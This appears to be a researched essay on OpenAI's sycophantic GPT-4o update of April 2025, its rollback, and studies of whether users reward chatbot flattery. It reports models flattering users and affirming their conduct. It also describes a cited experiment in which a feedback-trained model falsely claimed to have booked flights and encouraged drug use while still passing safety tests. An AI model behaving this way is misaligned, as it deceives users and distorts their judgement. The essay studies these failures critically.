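The claim that HH brought people back more often comes from the four unnamed employees. OpenAI lists patterns of use among the things its A/B tests measure, but does not say that HH increased return visits. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, spoke on the record about bringing in an outside firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, which he said was controversial inside the company. The newspaper reports that by April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

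The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. According to OpenAI, its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. A Slack channel about sycophancy suggests that the team had identified the fault by name. Both could be true, because OpenAI also says that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and a discussion is not a formal test result. But if the employees are right, staff had largely detected the problem before launch, and Model Behavior lacked the authority to stop a release. Neither account says who made the final decision, which Georgetown Law lists among its open questions.

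Lambert took the charitable view that a researcher's core skill is improving measurable scores, and here many scores looked good while a few colleagues had a bad feeling. Strange models are common, and it is hard to tell whether the strangeness is real or imagined. Some respected people in AI suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose, but Lambert rejected this. The people who train model behaviour at the leading companies had told Lambert that user retention was not remotely their concern.

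This is compatible with the newspaper's account. The people who trained HH may never have thought about retention, but someone then compared several versions and noticed which one brought users back. If flattery makes users more likely to return, a company that chooses its models this way will get more flattery even if nobody asks for it.

In its first post, OpenAI attributed the mistake to relying on short-term feedback without fully accounting for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. An observer quoted by Fortune suggested that short comparisons might mislead because flattering answers probably win side by side, but users hate flattery once it is everywhere. Google's short advertising tests had the same weakness.

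### From release to rollback

The public part of the episode lasted less than a week:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing HH.
- **Friday 25 April:** The release was complete. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". The release notes mentioned memory, science and "subtle changes" to the way the model responds, but not the thumbs signal. On the same day, a user complained on X that the model had been feeling "very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025).
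- **Sunday 27 April:** Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable.
- **Tuesday 29 April:** OpenAI announced the reversal. Altman said that the rollback for paying users would finish later that day, as The Decoder (2025) reported.

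The new system prompt told the model to be warm but honest and to avoid flattery. It was a stopgap while OpenAI restored the previous model. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared it with the old prompt, which had told the model to match the user's "vibe". OpenAI later said that instruction had not caused the problem. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that when a model is fine-tuned to flatter, the tendency is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so changing its instructions can't simply switch it off.

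OpenAI could act this fast because it still had the old model and ran every copy of the new one itself. Any bad decisions users had made on ChatGPT's advice over the weekend were harder to reverse.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as launch-blocking, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good;
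- add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- give spot checks more weight in the final decision;
- let volunteers try some updates before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The first promise deals with the authority to stop a launch, which in April a safety evaluation had and Model Behavior, which could only advise, did not. The second deals with detection. OpenAI also said in its first post that it would revise how it collects and uses feedback, to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help more with flattery that users tire of than with flattery they keep enjoying.

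None of the promises stopped OpenAI from considering usage figures before a launch. A tester who objected to a popular model would have better standing than before, but would still be asking colleagues to give up a version that users came back to. OpenAI also made the promises before it began its growth drive that October, so it had not yet had to keep them under that pressure.

Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside to verify them. OpenAI provided some evidence the following month, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model. In the GPT-5 technical report, OpenAI listed less sycophancy among the model's main advances and reported that, in early A/B tests, sycophancy had fallen by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users compared with GPT-4o. So OpenAI had built a measure of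 sycophancy and was using it on live traffic within about three months.

### Was this a successful correction?

An optimist can point out that OpenAI withdrew a model that had won its own popularity test, within four days of completing the release. It then published a second, unusually frank explanation. Willison, who had found the first post thin, compared this one to a good engineering report on a service outage. That June, OpenAI also withdrew a version of its o4-mini model after less than a week, because automated monitoring, rather than a public outcry, had alerted it to a rise in flagged content.

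OpenAI's withdrawal of HH is also weak evidence against the prediction that companies will be slow to fix faults that increase use. It is weak because HH had become an embarrassment by the Sunday, and keeping it might have driven away more users than the flattery attracted.

Pessimists have a good argument that more plausible flattery could have won the same A/B test without provoking anyone to post screenshots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH right away. Its flattery was also crude. When someone mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". However, OpenAI says it was monitoring early use and internal signals as well as feedback, so complaints may not have been its only evidence.

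The version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG and released in late March, is a bigger problem for the optimists, because there are signs that it was too flattering as well. The newspaper points out that Altman's complaint about "the last couple of" updates covered GG as well as HH. The user who wrote to him on 25 April complained about how the model had felt "lately", when HH was at most a day old. Altman and other leaders had also received a run of strange emails in March, before HH existed, from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

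OpenAI described GG as having "more balanced responses", which was true compared with HH. The newspaper reports that the company did not want to go back any further because GG was better than its predecessor at maths, science and coding. OpenAI had combined those gains and the personality change in a single model, so it could not restore the earlier personality without losing the gains.

GPT-4o stayed the default until August 2025, and paying users could still choose it until OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they struggled to contain its potential for harm, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima.

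## Do users reward flattery, so that the market works against fixing it?

OpenAI's A/B test of April 2025 suggested that users liked a flattering model, but one test of one update can't show whether flattery helps sell chatbots in general. Two large studies from 2026 seem to give opposite answers. In one, people trusted a flattering chatbot more and were keener to use it again. In the other, people slightly preferred the chatbot that flattered them less. The studies compared different levels of flattery, and together they suggest that users reward it up to roughly the level that current chatbots provide. If so, a company has a commercial reason to remove flattery above that level, but much less reason to go below it.

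### Advice about personal quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading AI models affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than people did, on average. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from Am I the Asshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. Readers had voted against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

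Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how this affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or disapproved of their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own in a live chat of eight rounds. After the chat, those who had talked to the flattering version were about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10 per cent less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote a message to the other person, half of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

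Participants rated their likelihood of returning about 13 per cent higher after flattery than after disapproval, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in the live chat. They also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and trusted the chatbot more.

Cheng and colleagues also varied the style of the replies. Warm, human-sounding replies and flat, machine-like ones had much the same effect on how people judged the dispute. A company therefore can't fix the problem by making its chatbot sound less warm. It would have to change what the chatbot tells users about their own conduct, which seems to be what users liked.

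Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair". Customers who mistake flattery for impartiality have no reason to look for a more candid model, so competition is a weaker remedy. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy and that market forces alone are unlikely to limit the harm. They suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model is released.

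The 13 per cent figure is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it might seem. The researchers asked participants whether they intended to return, but didn't measure whether they did. They also left out a neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from a dislike of criticism, and a company might be able to avoid criticising people without telling them they were right.

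### Economic decisions and extra flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions of the kind economists study, such as how to invest some money, how much to share with a stranger or how large a tax bill would be. Each person did ten of the 30 tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a chatbot instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Many of the decisions affected how much the participants earned.

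The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The extra instructions increased this to 77 per cent. After each chat, participants rated it from 1 to 5 for usefulness and enjoyment, and chose whether a later conversation should use the same chatbot or a different one. For a random 1 per cent of participants, the researchers carried out one of these choices. They also varied the underlying model, which allows a comparison between the appeal of flattery and the appeal of a newer model:

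| Effect on | Extra flattery | GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Choosing the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

The fall of 1.5 points could be due to chance, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 0.1, so the extra flattery is very unlikely to have meaningfully increased repeat use. Improving the model would have been a far better way to get people to return.

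Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing considerations. Most were a little less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version with extra instructions. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. OpenAI's reported reduction in sycophancy between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is compatible with this, because one company can improve while the industry average stays flat.

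The advice also did less harm than most researchers expected. Without a chat, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 per cent had predicted that the gap would widen. People also became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer.

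The likely explanation is that slanted advice still contains information. More than a third of the ordinary chatbot's considerations went against the user's leaning, and some of its facts were new to people. Users may also correct for the slant. People who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than those who used it less. Someone who returns to a sycophantic chatbot has therefore not necessarily been fooled, and a company could reasonably argue that its product helps people despite its slant.

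With extra flattery, the gap narrowed by only 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect. So the flattery removed most of the chatbot's moderating influence, but customers' usefulness ratings fell by only 0.07 points. A company could easily miss a drop that small among the other effects of an update.

### How both results can hold

The two experiments compared different parts of the range:

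| Study | Less flattering version | More flattering version | What people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproves of the user's conduct | Affirms it about as often as commercial models do | The more flattering version: stated likelihood of returning was 13% higher |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Similar to commercial models | More sycophantic than all 102 models tested | The less flattering version: people chose it again slightly more often |

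Conlon and Schwardmann write that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the level of flattery that users prefer to either more or less.

How much users reward flattery also depends on the subject of the conversation. People in a quarrel want to hear that they behaved decently, but someone estimating a tax bill mostly wants the right number. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found evidence of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two answers. Overall, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28 per cent of cases and less agreeable in 20 per cent, a gap of about 9 percentage points. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the gap was 23 points. Cheng and colleagues studied cases of this sort, and few of the 30 economic tasks resemble them.

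The Chatbot Arena result also suggests that a company can choose how strongly its data rewards flattery. In another set of preferences, collected from annotators in five countries to capture diverse values, the corresponding gap was −2 points, so those annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The two groups saw different examples, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company that wanted a less flattering model could start by changing whom it asks and what it asks them to judge. The obstacle is that its customers may resemble the Arena voters more than the annotators.

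A third difference is that Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do, while Conlon and Schwardmann asked for a choice that might take effect. Such a choice is usually better evidence than a stated intention, although a 1 per cent chance of taking effect is a weak incentive. Both experiments also differ from the situation of a real subscriber deciding which app to open.

The flat trend since 2024 doesn't suggest that competition is making models steadily more sycophantic, but the trend would also be flat if companies had found the level of flattery users like and stayed there. They would lose users by going above that level, which would give them a motive to correct an excess, but they would also lose users by going below it. OpenAI's response in April 2025 fits this pattern. It withdrew HH within days and restored GG, which itself showed signs of being too flattering.

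The trend could have other causes. Companies may train their models in similar ways, or their safety staff may be holding down a tendency that would otherwise grow. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to offer users an ordinary chatbot and a less flattering one and see which they kept using, but Conlon and Schwardmann tested only an increase in flattery.

### Do people tire of it?

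Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing a decrease in flattery, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with three unlabelled versions of a chatbot. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The researchers made the neutral version by using a second AI step to remove validating language. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6 per cent of participants chose the one that supported their views, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance.

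People who chose the supportive version tended to say it had understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Developers might therefore be able to satisfy these users with a chatbot that shows it has understood their situation without endorsing their conclusion. The experiment didn't test that combination, though, and a company that moved from the supportive version to the neutral one would probably disappoint more people than it pleased, at least on personal matters.

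OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction will help most if users tire of flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated use in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Each person in the chatbot groups had up to 12 conversations about personal problems with a single version of the chatbot. People with the sycophantic version felt better understood from the start, and that feeling grew faster than with the neutral version, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions. They also continued to find it more helpful. People with the other versions were not significantly more likely to drop out, but all participants were paid to stay.

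Three weeks may be too short for users to get bored, and the sycophantic version was presumably less grating than HH. Still, these results give no reason to think that a company would discover flattery is unprofitable by running its A/B tests for two more weeks.

The harm was to users' satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, which a company would not normally track. At the end of the study, people with the sycophantic chatbot rated this satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral version. The sycophantic chatbot's users spent about as much time with other people as before, but they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family.

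The drop in satisfaction with friends is small, and the researchers had listed it in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main one. They also picked topics on which users were likely to be considering something unwise, so the effects may be weaker in ordinary use. But a company that tracked only usage would count users' greater readiness to consult the chatbot as a success and miss the drop in satisfaction.

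### What happens when developers train on users' reactions

Williams and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that user feedback costs a developer nothing to collect and that training on it fits the developer's commercial interests. In their therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use. They also simulated customers who asked a chatbot to book a flight or similar service. The booking tool always returned an error, which the customer couldn't see.

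Customers tended to give poor feedback when the chatbot admitted the error. Over several rounds of training, the model learned to talk the customer out of the trip or to claim falsely that it had made the booking. Customers gave a thumbs-up before they could discover the truth.

A real company would have a strong motive to fix this, because the customer would find out at the airport and want their money back. But someone who follows flattering advice about a quarrel may lose a friend and never connect the loss with the chatbot. Training on the same thumbs-up signal can therefore produce both faults that customers complain about and faults that make them more loyal.

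Even a company that wants to fix such a fault may wrongly believe it has succeeded. Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into the training, which barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes left a subtler form of manipulation.

In later work at Meta, Han and colleagues used real users' reactions to train a model to earn more hearts. The biggest increases came in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, which are close to the subjects on which Cheng and colleagues found that flattery distorted people's judgement. Users gave a heart to only about one message in a thousand, so a small number of reactions influenced how the model responded to everyone. The model that predicted hearts also tended to penalise justified refusals and was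 poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones.

Nie and colleagues, who build Meta's AI characters, judged predictions of users' reactions unsuitable as a direct reward signal. Thumbs-up ratings, like hearts, often came with goodbyes and compliments, so training on them risked repeating ChatGPT's trouble with sycophancy. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions, even when these led to better answers later, and this pushed the model towards long replies. The team kept the predictions only as an extra score for ranking possible training examples. It made this change after the failure of version 12, which had reduced engagement, so this correction too had a commercial motive.

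### Users who notice

Some users recognise flattery and object to it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, covering July to December 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew were bad. Others asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed, or compared the reply with one from Claude or Gemini. One person gave up on a project after realising that their confidence in it had come from ChatGPT's praise.

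A few of these users moved to a rival, but many stayed and worked around the flattery. Roughly 8 per cent of the discussions concerned custom instructions for making ChatGPT more critical, and some people learned to skip the compliments. A company can keep such customers by offering them a setting and leave the default unchanged for everybody else, so even the users who seem most likely to push the market toward a fix may not bring one about.

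The forum's users were divided. Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 9 per cent of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy, while 10 per cent were positive about it or about related behaviour. Several people said that validation had helped them through trauma, depression or isolation. Because the researchers counted words and found the posts by searching for terms such as "flattery", the percentages are rough and can't show how many users notice sycophancy. They do suggest that a product manager could find support on the forum for either reducing sycophancy or leaving it alone.

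### Flattery without any reward for agreement

Users who check a chatbot's answers can also encourage flattery, depending on which answers they check. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that gains nothing from agreement itself. The company advertises how reliable its AI is, perhaps based on a mathematics test, but a user asking about something else doesn't know whether the AI is equally reliable there. The company decides in advance how the AI will turn its evidence into answers, and wants the user to end up as confident as possible that the AI is as reliable as advertised.

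Suppose, for example, that a homeowner expects an extension to cost £20,000 and the AI's evidence points to £30,000. A very reliable AI should rely almost entirely on its evidence. If it gives the evidence a weight of 0.97, it will answer £29,700. A less reliable one should stay closer to the homeowner's estimate, and with a weight of 0.3 its honest answer is £23,000. Bold answers are therefore a sign of reliability, and the company with the weaker AI gains by exaggerating:

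answer = user's estimate + k × (honest answer − user's estimate)

If nobody checks, the best value of k for the company is √(0.97/0.3), or about 1.8, and the AI answers £25,400. If the homeowner checks a random quarter of all answers, k falls to 1.19 and the answer to about £23,600. More checking brings k closer to the honest value of 1, but k never reaches it.

People rarely check answers at random, though. They tend to accept an answer that matches what they expected and check one that surprises them. A check hurts the weaker AI's reputation even when it has answered honestly, because its honest answers tend to be less accurate. The company can avoid some checks by keeping answers close to what the user already thinks, so its best answer about the extension may now be below £23,000. In one worked example with the same two weights, Cheng and Reshidi found that the company's best policy moved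 about 85 per cent of answers towards the user's view.

This result is theoretical, and it assumes that a company tunes its answers to protect its reputation and that users know how it does so. If something like it happens in practice, developers could remove every reward for agreement from training and still have a motive to flatter. Asking users to check everything equally would only replace flattery with exaggeration. In the model, sycophancy fades when the AI is nearly as reliable on the user's topic as the company advertises. Better models would narrow the gap between actual and advertised reliability, and companies already have plenty of reasons to build them. Companies could also narrow it by advertising reliability subject by subject, but that would mean telling customers where the product is weak.

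## Did the correction last once growth was at stake?

OpenAI kept part of its correction over the next 18 months and weakened another part. In August 2025, it made a less flattering model the default in ChatGPT, and it did not reverse that decision during two internal emergencies over growth. But it restored access to GPT-4o for paying users who missed it. That December, its chief executive told staff to make "better use of user signals", the kind of feedback that had helped make GPT-4o flattering.

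A change to a chatbot can serve users' considered interests (what they would want on reflection) or their immediate preferences (what pleases them during the chat). Many changes serve both. The table shows which way each main step seems to have moved ChatGPT.

| Date | Step | Moved towards |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Break reminders, and help with personal decisions in place of verdicts | Considered interests |
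| August 2025 | A less validating default model, GPT-5 | Considered interests |
| August 2025 | GPT-4o restored for paying users | Immediate preferences |
| October 2025 | Code Orange, with a target for daily users | Immediate preferences, judging by the reason given |
| By November 2025 | A choice of personalities | Unclear |
| December 2025 | Code red: speed and reliability ahead of advertising | Both |
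| December 2025 | Code red: "better use of user signals" | Immediate preferences, probably |
| February 2026 | GPT-4o retired from ChatGPT | Considered interests |
| October 2026 | New written rules against seeking immediate approval | Considered interests, on paper |

### What OpenAI said it was optimising for

Days before it released GPT-5, OpenAI set out its aims in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. But it said it also paid attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly, because that showed ChatGPT was useful.

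This drops session length, the measure that misled the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and keeps the return rate. The return rate is a better measure because someone who wasted an hour yesterday may stay away today. But people may return to a product that gives them only a fraction of the benefit it could. HH, the update OpenAI withdrew in April, had reportedly done well on return visits.

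OpenAI announced product changes at the same time, and ChatGPT began interrupting long sessions with a pop-up asking whether it was a good time for a break. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the reminder gives users a chance to act on their considered preferences. It is a mild measure, because users can dismiss it by clicking "Keep chatting".

Under the other, more ambitious change, ChatGPT would stop giving an answer to questions like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" and help the person weigh the decision. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery distorted people's judgement in personal disputes, so OpenAI had picked a good place to intervene.

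OpenAI proposed to judge itself by whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to ChatGPT for support. That is a decent standard, but nobody can measure it the way they count daily users. The company said it was getting better at measuring long-term usefulness, but it did not name a way to distinguish good return visits from bad ones.

### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

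By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5 was far less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Outside tests also found it safer, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said that GPT-5 was better at noticing mental health problems and gave advice specific to the condition instead of only recommending a crisis line. But it could not detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found that GPT-5 responded much better in simulated crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. Both groups tested how the model handles distress, which only partly overlaps with sycophancy.

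OpenAI had also started looking for harm that it had missed in the spring, when its investigators were searching for fraud and foreign influence operations. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15 per cent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

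When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users hated the new model, which they called colder, and felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back.

OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users knowing that it was too flattering, and did not fix it. In OpenAI's defence, someone who selects the older model from a menu and pays for it every month is hardly acting on impulse, and some users say that validation has helped them. But even a settled preference for GPT-4o could come from mistaking its flattery for objectivity. OpenAI did limit the damage by keeping GPT-5 as the default, so users got GPT-4o only if they chose it.

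The complaints are weak evidence that honesty drives users away. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and people who found it cold may have missed GPT-4o's tone, its habits or just its familiarity. OpenAI would have learned more by releasing a version of GPT-4o with only the flattery reduced.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after first trying to. This served users' considered interests, but the commercial risk was smaller by then because the model was an option for subscribers and no longer what everyone used.

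Meanwhile, OpenAI had found another way to please people who wanted more warmth. In mid-October 2025, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax some restrictions, including the one on erotic chat for adults. By November, users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

The best argument for these settings is that warmth can be separated from flattery, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggested. OpenAI draws a similar line in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may pick up a preference about tone from context, but should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only when explicitly instructed to.

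The "friendly" personality may give users a pleasant tone without harming their judgement. But if it also agrees with them more, OpenAI has kept the flattery and made it an option users can select. One could test this by describing the same quarrels to each personality and counting how often it sides with the user.

### Code Orange

In October 2025, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo listed goals, including raising daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

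The company was under pressure from Google, whose chatbot, Gemini, had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, according to Platformer.

OpenAI could have met a target for daily users without more flattery, by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a newer model did much more for repeat use than extra flattery. Code Orange is worrying because of Turley's diagnosis. If managers think a safety repair is holding back growth, the staff who have to deliver that growth have a reason to undo some of the repair. The employees' account covers the goal and the reasoning behind it but does not establish what engineers then changed.

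During Google's code yellow of 2019, the head of search objected to his team's role in chasing revenue. The published account of Code Orange mentions no one at OpenAI who raised a similar objection.

### Can engagement be healthy?

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the newspaper that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. In its August statement, OpenAI said its goals were aligned with its users' goals, since people will want to stay subscribed long term if ChatGPT really helps them. This reasonably describes most use. Someone who opens ChatGPT every morning to fix spreadsheets is probably better off for it, and a company that ignored return visits would miss that benefit.

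OpenAI's second argument is that adults should decide for themselves. Its staff had argued about this in 2020, when Replika, an app for creating AI friends, was using the company's technology. Some employees said that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Others, including the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger, thought the arrangement was too risky, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger now says that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

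Critics can also point to research that OpenAI itself began with MIT in autumn 2024. The researchers analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode made no difference, although the researchers had expected it to.

Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a company that measures success by return visits will count some people who are doing badly among its best customers, and it cannot identify them from usage data alone. To pursue "healthy engagement", it would need a second measure, such as a regular survey of how users are getting on, and someone with the authority to act when the two measures conflict.

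The two sides also disagree about how many people are at risk. Altman has written of "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this may understate the danger, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. Those studies estimate how many people might be susceptible, while OpenAI's 0.07 per cent is the share of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so both figures could be right. The argument that adults should be free to choose is weakest for susceptible people, because the chatbot may be impairing the judgement they would use to choose.

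### Code red

On Monday 1 December 2025, Altman moved OpenAI up to "code red", which Search Engine Journal describes as a higher level than Code Orange. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told staff it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and that other projects, including advertising, would have to wait. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*, the memo called for ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, better personalised and able to handle a wider range of questions. OpenAI temporarily reassigned staff and held daily calls to push the work along.

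OpenAI put off advertising to improve its product, which compares well with Google's code yellow, an effort to close a gap in advertising revenue. The sacrifice was smaller than it sounds, because ChatGPT did not yet carry advertisements and OpenAI was only postponing the income. Still, a company that cared only about the next quarter's revenue would have put advertising first. Faster and more reliable answers also serve people both in the moment and on reflection.

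The instruction about user signals is harder to defend. In the Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) interpreted it as a call to rely more on feedback from users, such as one-click ratings, rather than on assessments by professionals. They write that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this feedback and could now benefit from it. One person who had worked on the model said that training on user signals had given daily active users a "'wow' bump".

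Schechner and colleagues also report that much of this feedback came from ChatGPT showing users two responses, millions of times a day, and asking which they preferred. OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal known internally as LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals improved little on the company's tests of science and reasoning, but users loved the model. Engineers therefore kept using the signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

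GPT-4o's flattery had causes that predated the thumbs-up signal OpenAI added in April 2025. User preferences had shaped the model from the beginning, which may be why GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also too flattering. Removing the thumbs-up signal would have left the older signals in place.

Users may still have benefited despite the lack of progress in science and reasoning. A model could win these comparisons by explaining things more clearly or better understanding what someone is asking, without raising its physics score. But developers need to watch a signal closely when it increases use far more than ability, because it gives people's immediate preferences a great deal of influence over the model.

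Altman's phrase "better use" might mean giving more weight to clicks, or filtering out the flattery and looking at satisfaction over months, as OpenAI had promised in its first apology. The reporters' account of Altman's thinking favours the first reading, but the published extracts do not cover how engineers carried out the instruction. OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, a little over a week after the memo, which left hardly any time to retrain it. In February 2026, the company said that ChatGPT was growing again, according to The Decoder. The growth could have come from better models, more personalisation or more flattery.

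These months were the first real test of whether OpenAI would keep a correction through a bad quarter. It did in one respect, because it never made GPT-4o the default again, even while the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. But within eight months of the rollback, OpenAI had also set a growth target and returned to the kind of feedback that had caused the problem.

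Google's progress gave OpenAI a reason to prioritise fixing slow and unreliable answers over selling advertisements. It also made popularity with users more urgent, which made it more tempting for OpenAI to rely on the feedback that had produced flattery. Competition speeds up the correction of flattery less than that of slow or unreliable answers, because many users do not recognise flattery as a fault.

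### What OpenAI's written rules require

OpenAI kept rules against sycophancy and upselling in its Model Spec while it was pursuing growth. The version that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October, the month of Code Orange, compared the model to a conscientious employee who should not say yes to everything "like a sycophant". It also barred the model from pursuing revenue or upselling on OpenAI's behalf, a rule that no user or outside developer can switch off. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading from the free plan for some light coding help, and the model is supposed to reply that the free plan may well be enough.

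The rule governs what the model tries to do, but a model can become flattering without trying to earn anyone money if its developer rewards the responses that users like. OpenAI partly closed this gap in March 2026, when it said the same section also commits the company to optimise responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But OpenAI decides which time counts as non-beneficial. The company also says that the Model Spec covers neither its training methods nor the whole product, so a manager could choose the version of ChatGPT that brings back the most users without breaking any rule addressed to the model.

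OpenAI treats a mismatch between a model's behavior and the company's published rules as a serious bug, which it may fix by changing either the model or the rules. It could therefore loosen the rules to allow more flattery, but they are public and dated, so critics could compare the versions. If it allowed more flattery without changing the rules, it would be breaking them.

OpenAI has also begun to publish results. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well the company's models follow the Model Spec. The company says its models have improved broadly over time, but acknowledges that older ones look slightly worse because it judged them by newer rules. The tests cover as many rules as possible with a few examples each, and OpenAI relies on separate assessments for sycophancy. A broad score like this is good at revealing a neglected rule,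 but it would be a poor way to find a model that flatters only certain users, as Williams and colleagues' did, or one that becomes more agreeable over a long conversation. Conlon and Schwardmann, who tested models from across the industry, found no clear decline in sycophancy since 2024.

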